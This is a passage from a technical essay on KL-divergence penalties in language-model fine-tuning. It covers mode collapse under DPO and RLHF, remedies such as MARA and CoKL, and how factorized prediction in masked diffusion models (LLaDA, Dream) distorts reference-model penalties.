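$$\Delta^* = \Delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{r(y^+) - r(y^-)}{\beta}.$$

If the reference's margin is below $-\left(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\right)/\beta$, $\Delta^*$ is negative, and the optimal policy still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. With a reward difference of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the margin must be below −10. Two 100-token answers reach that if the rejected one's log-probability is higher by an average of slightly more than 0.1 per token. Yang and colleagues show that DPO's loss can then keep falling while the model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. They propose adding a constraint that favors the preferred answer.

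Their condition is useful, but I don't think it marks a point where DPO and RLHF diverge. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy is flexible enough, DPO's expected loss is lowest at $\Delta^*$, whether $\Delta^*$ is positive or negative. Below the threshold, both methods lead to the same wrong ranking. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the RLHF optimum also ranks the rejected answer higher there, but regard this as the correct trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference model.

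### A good reference doesn't keep the tuned model diverse

Suppose the reference is sound and gives both styles half the probability. The tuned model may still use only one. GX-Chen and colleagues explain this from the formula for the optimum. Dividing its values for two answers removes the normalizing constant, and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1) - R(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

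Any difference in reward $R$ is divided by $\beta$ and then exponentiated, so a small $\beta$ magnifies it. At $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer $e^{100}$ (about $10^{43}$) times more likely.

The penalty can't prevent this because dropping a mode increases it so little. With two equally likely answers, always giving the better one adds $0.001 \times \ln 2$, or about 0.0007, to the penalty and raises the average reward by 0.05.

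A penalty on forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, discourages a policy from dropping anything in the reference, but it may not solve the problem. The table uses GX-Chen and colleagues' formulas to show how much probability the slightly worse answer keeps at the optimum when the rewards differ by 0.1 and the reference gives each answer 50%.

| $\beta$ | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
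|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.001 | $4 \times 10^{-44}$ | 0.5% |

Both penalties concentrate the policy on the better answer when $\beta$ is small, which supports GX-Chen and colleagues' view that the strength of the penalty matters more than its direction. But the other answer still appears occasionally when its probability is 0.5%, and effectively never when it is $10^{-44}$. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty "prevents mode collapse" in the sense that every answer keeps a nonzero probability, but the last row shows that this probability can be too small to matter in practice.

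When two answers earn equal rewards, the last term in the formula disappears and the optimum keeps the two answers in the same proportions as the reference at every $\beta$. If 95% of writers solve a problem one way and 5% another, a perfectly trained model uses the two methods in those proportions. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, because they call a policy multimodal only if all high-reward answers are likely, but it is the right result for someone who wants to stay close to the writers.

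In their simplest experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the base model already favored. According to the formula, the optimum should have kept both answers unless the base model favored one extremely strongly, so the training process probably caused much of the collapse.

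Their remedy, MARA, changes the reward. It picks a good answer $z$ that the reference finds likely, and gives every answer $y$ above a quality threshold the reward

$$R(z) + \beta\left(\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right).$$

Substituting this into the ratio formula cancels the reference's preferences, so all good answers become equally likely. In the "1 or 2" task, many runs gave both answers about equally often. On open-ended chat questions, MARA with reverse KL scored 1.45 on a separate reward model, compared with 1.28 for the algorithm it modified. The average number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.88 to 4.14, but a measure of diversity in meaning fell slightly.

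MARA gives the largest bonus to the answers that are least likely under the reference. If the reward model wrongly rates an answer above the threshold, that answer becomes as likely as the good ones, however rare it was in the reference. MARA therefore removes the penalty's protection where it is most needed. In the driving example, if the value function overrated hitting the obstacle, hitting it would become as likely as turning.

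Researchers disagree about the cause of collapse. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, attribute it to the mode-seeking character of reverse KL, and say that a penalty toward the reference doesn't address this. Their method, DMPO, samples a group of answers and trains the model to spread its probability over them according to their rewards. On hard optimization puzzles, it reached 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, a standard algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. This result doesn't settle the dispute, because DMPO changes both the target distribution and how the model approaches it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes collapse to maximizing expected reward, and argues that the KL penalty only counteracts it.

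### Rewards that only mark answers right or wrong

In mathematics and programming, a checker often gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Since all correct answers get the same reward, small reward differences can't explain a loss of diversity among them. Dymetman shows that as $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, the ideal optimum approaches the *filtered model*, the base model restricted to its correct answers. If the only correct answers have probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18% under the base model, the filtered model gives them 20%, 44% and 36%.

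A real model may be unable to represent the filtered model. For two policies with accuracies $\mu$ and $\mu'$, the difference in the penalized objective is

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = (\mu' - \mu) - \beta\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right].$$

At $\beta = 0.01$, one extra percentage point of accuracy offsets one nat of divergence. Repeating one memorized answer is easy and nearly always correct, while producing every correct answer in the right proportions is hard, so optimization tends toward the memorized answer.

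This happens in Dymetman's toy language, which has nine valid sequences. The model that sees only the previous token can reliably produce the three that repeat one token three times. At $\beta = 0.2$, it put 97% of its probability on those three, and at $\beta = 0.1$, it put 97% on just one. Six valid sequences that hold about 49% of the filtered model's probability nearly vanished. The same kind of model could have come much closer to the filtered model, but only with lower accuracy. Dymetman calls the extension to real language models a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee.

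*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes applying the penalty only to correct answers. Let $Z$ be a model's probability of answering correctly, and let the superscripts $+$ and $-$ mark its distribution over correct and incorrect answers. Forward KL then splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) = \mathrm{KL}(Z_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,Z) + Z_{\text{ref}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^+\,\|\,\pi^+) + (1-Z_{\text{ref}})\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^-\,\|\,\pi^-).$$

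The first part, a divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, keeps the model close to its old accuracy, and the last keeps it close to its old mistakes. The new method, CoKL, penalizes only $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^+\,\|\,\pi^+)$. At its ideal optimum, the model is always correct and keeps the reference's proportions among correct answers, so it is the filtered model again. A wrong answer that the checker accepts still counts as correct, but it stays as rare among the accepted answers as it was in the reference, whereas MARA would make it as likely as the others.

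The same paper proves that an ordinary KL penalty keeps the optimal policy from reaching perfect accuracy. The shortfall is small at typical penalty strengths. For reverse KL, the optimal accuracy is $\sigma\left(\ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{1}{\beta}\right)$, where $q$ is the reference's accuracy and $\beta$ is the penalty strength. With $q = 0.3$, this is 54% at $\beta = 1$ but 99.99% at $\beta = 0.1$.

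The experiments used three sizes of Qwen3, trained first on mathematics and then on chat. In the table, a math score of 100 means the model kept all its mathematical skill, and 0 means it lost as much as it did without a penalty. For chat, 0 is the score before chat training, and 100 is the score after chat training without a penalty.

| Penalty | 0.6B: math | 0.6B: chat | 1.7B: math | 1.7B: chat | 4B: math | 4B: chat |
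|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, all answers | 68 | 85 | 26 | 102 | −340 | 78 |
| Forward KL, all answers | 71 | 93 | 73 | 98 | 45 | 102 |
| Forward KL, correct answers | 74 | 95 | 73 | 98 | 43 | 104 |
| CoKL | 72 | 101 | 75 | 101 | 46 | 104 |

CoKL had the best overall average at every size, but its lead over the other forward penalties was small. Changing from reverse to forward KL made far more difference for the two larger models. The forward penalties train on saved answers from the reference, so rehearsing old answers may explain much of their success. The −340 may reflect only a small loss, because this scale would exaggerate small losses if the largest model forgot little without a penalty.

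### How much current training still uses the penalty

The penalty is still common, but developers no longer treat it as essential. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) calls it ubiquitous in reinforcement learning for language models, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) lists reverse KL as the default in popular training software such as verl. But *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes that DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two successful recipes for training reasoning models, omit the penalty.

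The choice seems to depend on the reward. Developers usually keep a fixed reference to limit how much the policy exploits mistakes in a learned reward model. A program that checks a mathematical answer is harder to exploit. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that different subjects benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. This is only one developer's report, and other developers' practices may differ.

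Smaller projects also differ on whether to use the penalty. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which trains a model for chemistry, penalizes moving away from its supervised model to prevent damage to the model's language and formatting. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains a model to use software tools, includes the penalty in its formula but sets its weight to 0.0.

Even with a nonzero weight, the penalty may not work as intended. Shah and colleagues examined how training code estimates it. If the code adds the plain log-ratio directly to the loss, the resulting gradient is zero on average, so it doesn't pull the model toward the reference. Adding the same log-ratio to the reward gives the correct gradient, and such setups produced better models in their tests. GRPO's usual version of the penalty has a biased gradient, and GX-Chen and colleagues mention that it may have been estimating forward KL by accident.

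Evidence on whether the penalty keeps training stable is mixed. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), the penalty reduced forgetting but didn't consistently prevent collapse at high learning rates. Replaying earlier successes kept training stable on mathematics. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a KL term when rewards were sparse, but that term kept the policy near its own recent version rather than a fixed reference.

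Other methods keep the penalty but change the reference during training. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a running average of the model's past versions, and other methods periodically reset the reference to the current model. If each round reaches its optimum and the reward stays the same, each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $e^{R/\beta}$. Ten rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ then lead to the same policy as one round at $\beta = 0.01$ with the original reference. The penalty still limits how fast the model moves away from the original reference, but with enough resets it doesn't limit the total distance.

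## Reference models that predict several tokens at once

A model that generates one token at a time avoids averaging because each token depends on the ones before it. *Masked diffusion language models* give up some of that dependence for speed. They start with an answer that is all blanks. At each step, the network takes the prompt and the partly filled answer and outputs a separate probability distribution for every blank. A decoding rule then fills some of the blanks, usually those where the network is most confident. LLaDA and Dream, two open models with 8 and 7 billion parameters, work this way.

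When one step fills several blanks, the model picks each token without knowing what it is picking for the others. If $K$ is the set of blanks it fills and $x_t$ is the partly filled answer, then

$$p(x_K \,|\, x_t) = \prod_{i \in K} p(x_i \,|\, x_t).$$

This is *factorized prediction*, and it produces the closest analogue in language to steering at the obstacle.

### Two plausible words that don't go together

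Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models*, give the example of a sentence that begins "He is from" and ends with two blanks. Suppose the blanks are "San Diego" in half the training data and "New York" in the other half. The first word is then equally likely to be "San" or "New", and the second is equally likely to be "Diego" or "York". If the model picks the two words independently, each of the four combinations, including "San York" and "New Diego", has a probability of a quarter.

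The table shows the reverse KL, in nats, of four policies from this factorized reference and from the true distribution.

| Policy | Against the factorized reference | Against the true distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Always "New York" | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Always "San York" | 1.39 | infinite |
| "San Diego" and "New York" equally often | 0.69 | 0 |
| All four pairs equally often | 0 | infinite |

Always writing "San York" has the same penalty as always writing "New York", $\ln 4$. The only policy with no penalty is wrong half the time, while a policy that exactly matches the writers has a penalty of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

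As with the Gaussian clone, training did not fail here. For a factorized model $q_1(x)\,q_2(y)$, the quantity that cloning minimizes splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln q_1(x)\,q_2(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln q_1(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln q_2(y)\right].$$

Each part of the loss is lowest when the model matches the *marginals*, meaning how often each word appears in that position. The best fit reproduces these frequencies but doesn't capture which words go together, much as a fitted Gaussian matches only the mean and variance of the data.

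In *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026) give the forward KL that remains even when every marginal is exact. It is the sum of the entropies at each position minus the entropy of the whole phrase. For the two cities, that is $2\ln 2 - \ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, and neither more data nor a larger network can reduce it.

An invalid pair can even be the most likely one. Suppose 30% of the writers are from San Diego, 30% from San Francisco and 40% from New York. The most common first word is "San" (60%) and the most common second word is "York" (40%), so the factorized model gives "San York" a probability of 24%. It gives San Diego and San Francisco 18% each and New York only 16%. The penalty for always writing "San York" is 1.43 nats, compared with 1.83 for always writing "New York". Against the true distribution, the penalty is infinite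 for "San York" and 0.92 nats for "New York", so the factorized reference reverses their ranking, as the averaged Gaussian did.

*Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu, 2026) gives an example of a pretrained model mixing two answers. The prompt had two blanks and stated that the answer was either Harry Potter or Star Wars. When the model predicted both words at once, its most likely answer was "Harry Wars". Predicting each word independently doesn't fully explain this. If only those two titles are possible, the more likely title has the more likely word in both positions, so a mixed pair can at best tie. The model's marginals must have been slightly off, or it gave some probability to other phrases.

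### The same problem in translation

Machine translation researchers had met this problem years earlier, when they tried to speed up translation by producing all the words at once. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (Gu, Bradbury and colleagues, 2017) named it the *multimodality problem*. "Thank you" can become "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" in German, but a model that chooses each word independently cannot allow both without also allowing "Danke Dank" and "Vielen schön". The paper compares such a model to a panel of translators who each supply one word without knowing what the others chose. According to *DePA* (2022), the resulting errors in longer sentences include repeated words, untranslated source words and ambiguous words translated in the wrong sense.

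Gu and colleagues tried two remedies similar to those for robots. One was a latent variable that fixes, before any word is chosen, how many German words each English word will produce. This removes many conflicts but not the one above, because both German phrases have two words.

The other remedy was to train an ordinary word-by-word translator, have it translate the training sentences, and use its output as the examples for the fast model. The word-by-word translator always renders "Thank you" the same way, so the fast model has only one mode to learn. Like LOM, which keeps one mode of the demonstrations, this method loses variety in order to avoid mixtures. The new examples were also somewhat worse translations than the originals. With these and other changes, the fast model came within 2.0 points of the word-by-word translator on BLEU, a standard 100-point measure of translation quality.

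### How factorized prediction enters fine-tuning

Fine-tuning with a KL penalty requires the probability of a whole answer under both the policy and the reference. A token-by-token model can compute this in one pass, but a masked diffusion model can't, because it may have filled in the blanks in many different orders over many steps. The estimate used for LLaDA averages over 128 random maskings of the answer, which takes too much memory and computation to repeat at every update.

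Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *d1*, introduced a much cheaper estimate. They blank out the whole answer $o$, run the network once on the prompt $q$, and add up the log-probabilities of the tokens:

$$\log \pi(o|q) \approx \sum_k \log \pi(o_k \,|\, q, \text{all blank}).$$

This *mean-field approximation* scores a 256-token answer as if the model had filled every blank in one step, although their decoder fills only two per step. They use it for the policy, the policy's previous version and the reference, so the penalty compares two factorized distributions.

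A divergence between two factorized distributions is the sum of the divergences at each position, so it depends only on the marginals. For example, a policy could write "San York" half the time and "New Diego" the other half. It would never name a real city, but its penalty would be zero if its marginals matched the reference's. The penalty is also computed only from the network's predictions for a blank answer, so training could change how the network completes a half-written answer without increasing the penalty. In practice the same weights handle both cases, which probably limits how much one can change without the other.

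The estimate is crude, but it was good enough to train with. At a length of 256 tokens, supervised training followed by reinforcement learning raised LLaDA's accuracy from 19.5% to 32.0% on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number, and from 6.7% to 16.7% on small Sudoku grids. Accuracy rose from 76.7% to 81.1% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

### How far off the estimate is

*DiFFPO* (Zhao, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared the mean-field probabilities with those the model used as it filled each blank. At the first step the two are equal, because the answer is still blank. After that, the model conditions on the tokens it has already filled in, which the mean-field estimate leaves out. The KL divergence between the two, averaged over 100 prompts per dataset, grew steadily with each step.

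To fix this, they run the network on a second input, the partial answer at a random moment in decoding, and use it to score every token filled in after that moment. Assuming that a more complete answer is always more informative, they prove that this estimate is at least as accurate on average as the original. It helps most with tokens that the model fills in many steps apart. If the model fills in "San" and "York" in consecutive steps out of 256, the random moment falls between them only once in 256 tries.

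They also reweight the training samples, because the samples come from the real decoder while the update applies to the approximation. The table shows accuracy in percent for the best of five training runs.

| Method | Countdown | Sudoku | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA before training | 18.4 | 7.4 | 75.9 | 34.2 |
| Mean-field estimate (d1) | 34.4 | 24.5 | 79.2 | 35.6 |
| Two-stage estimate | 44.5 | 29.7 | 81.1 | 35.8 |
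| Two-stage estimate with reweighting | 48.8 | 43.2 | 83.5 | 36.4 |

A better estimate clearly helped on the puzzles and made less difference in mathematics. Zhao, Liang and colleagues left the KL penalty out of their objective, so these results don't concern the reference model. The estimate affected training only through the ratio between the policy's new and old probabilities, which determines the size of each update.

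They also prove that the real policy's expected reward is at most $\sqrt{2}\,M\epsilon$ below the approximation's, where $M$ is the largest reward and $\epsilon^2$ bounds the KL divergence from the approximation to the real policy. The bound becomes trivial once that divergence reaches half a nat. In the two-city example, the divergence is infinite because the approximation allows "San York" and the real policy doesn't.

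### Scoring partly filled answers

Several later methods hide a random share of the finished answer and score the hidden tokens given the visible ones. With the right weights, the average score over all maskings is a lower bound on the answer's log-probability, called the *evidence lower bound*. In the example of the two cities, this bound is exact for a perfect network. It is −0.69 for "New York" and minus infinity for "San York", because the network gives "York" zero probability when "San" is visible.

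However, a masking exposes the bad pair only if it hides exactly one of the two words, which happens a third of the time when the share of words to hide is chosen uniformly at random. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *GDSD* that training can work with as few as four maskings per answer. All four would miss the problem with "San York" about 20% of the time.

Tang and colleagues object to the bound for other reasons. It can be well below the true log-probability, and real decoders choose which blanks to fill by confidence, not at random. Both errors distort the ratio of new to old probabilities and can make training collapse. Their method, *guided denoiser self-distillation* (GDSD), doesn't use that ratio. It starts from the familiar formula for the optimum under a KL penalty and turns it into a target for the network's predictions on partly hidden answers:

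$$\mathbb{E}\left[(d_{\text{old}} - \psi A)^2 + \beta\, d_{\text{ref}}^2\right].$$

Here $d_{\text{old}}$ is how much the log-probability of the hidden tokens, given the visible ones, has changed since the policy's previous version, and $d_{\text{ref}}$ is the same difference measured from the reference. $A$ is the answer's advantage, and $\psi$ and $\beta$ set how strongly the advantage and the reference count. The first term raises the probability of the hidden tokens in good answers and lowers it in bad ones. The second term keeps the predictions near the reference's.

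The predictions are still factorized, so what the network can learn depends on which words are hidden. Suppose all four city pairs are equally common in the samples, and only real cities earn a reward. When both words are hidden, each word occurs in one good pair and one bad pair, so the first term doesn't favor any of them. When "San" is visible, the term correctly raises the probability of "Diego" and lowers that of "York". The reference term also takes the visible "San" into account when evaluating "York", which the mean-field penalty never does.

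The next table shows accuracy averaged over three answer lengths. ESPO is an earlier method that treats the whole answer as one action and scores it with the lower bound. The centered version of GDSD subtracts the average log-probability over the vocabulary at each position, which stops the network's outputs from drifting in scale.

| Method | Dream: Sudoku | Dream: Countdown | LLaDA: Sudoku | LLaDA: Countdown | LLaDA: GSM8K |
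|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.5 | 11.2 | 15.7 | 18.7 | 75.9 |
| Mean-field (d1) | 61.7 | 30.8 | 22.2 | 33.9 | 78.0 |
| ESPO | 71.8 | 66.8 | 86.0 | 81.0 | 82.4 |
| GDSD | 81.3 | 67.5 | 89.4 | 83.1 | 85.4 |
| GDSD, centered | 91.4 | 83.5 | 91.0 | 80.4 | 84.0 |

In four of the five columns, ESPO improves on the mean-field estimate by more than the better version of GDSD improves on ESPO. So most of the gain may come from scoring partly filled answers, which both ESPO and GDSD do. The comparison is loose, though, because the methods also differ in ways other than scoring, and Tang and colleagues took some of the competing results from earlier papers.

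A more exact method adds up the log-probabilities of the steps the decoder took. This requires a pass through the network for every step, and there can be hundreds. In *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*, Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026) derive a gradient that splits into one term per step, then compute it only for the steps where the model is least certain. They judge each of these steps by comparing the final reward with the reward for filling all the remaining blanks at once. That completion is factorized and may contain a mismatch such as "San York", but it serves only as a baseline, so a bad one adds noise to the update without biasing it.

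### Letting the model choose words jointly

Li and colleagues change the model's output instead. Their method, CoDD, multiplies the network's separate distributions by a small second model that has learned which tokens occur together, then normalizes the product exactly. The second model's hidden state has 1,024 possible values, which can record a choice such as "the city is New York" and so act much like the components of a mixture density network. Training the second model takes about three hours on one graphics card, with the language model frozen.

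The benefit was largest when the model had to fill many blanks at once, as expected if factorization causes much of the accuracy loss when decoding uses few steps. On GSM8K, Dream's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 74.8% with 256 decoding steps, from 56.2% to 67.0% with 128, and from 34.0% to 56.4% with 64. LLaDA's gains were smaller, and it had none in a few settings.

In its current form, CoDD would not fix the mean-field penalty. The mean-field estimate is computed with the entire answer hidden, and Li and colleagues switch CoDD off when 80% or more of the text is hidden because it made predictions worse in that range.

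### What the network still knows

A Gaussian clone loses the information that the demonstrations contained two different turns, and no sampling method can recover it. A masked diffusion model usually retains such distinctions. Li and colleagues show that the same LLaDA network that mixes parts of different city names when it fills the blanks in one step produces real names when it fills them one at a time, because "San" is already in place when it chooses the next word. The problem therefore comes from how fine-tuning evaluates the reference rather than from what the reference has learned.

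Decoders also avoid many of the bad combinations. In a 100-billion-parameter model studied by Zhong and colleagues, the tokens filled together were mostly punctuation, line breaks and stock phrases, which hardly depend on each other. In mathematics and code, the model filled tokens largely from left to right. This caution slows decoding. Across 58 benchmarks, the eight diffusion models they tested still performed worse than token-by-token models of similar size, and one of those that came closest filled only one token per step.

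None of these experiments shows that the approximated penalty itself causes a model to write invalid text. The d1 results come from training with the mean-field estimate in both the updates and the penalty, DiFFPO has no penalty, and Tang and colleagues attribute collapse to the probability ratios. There is also reason to expect the penalty to do less harm than an averaged Gaussian, which pulls a robot toward the obstacle. The mean-field penalty pulls each position toward the right word frequencies, and a decoder that fills one blank at a time can turn those frequencies into real cities. The main weakness is therefore that the penalty doesn't discourage "San York" if something else, such as a flawed reward, favors it.

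An experiment would separate these effects by training the same model with no penalty, with the mean-field penalty, and with a penalty computed along the actual decoding path. The updates would need to be otherwise identical, and the experiment would need to count invalid combinations.
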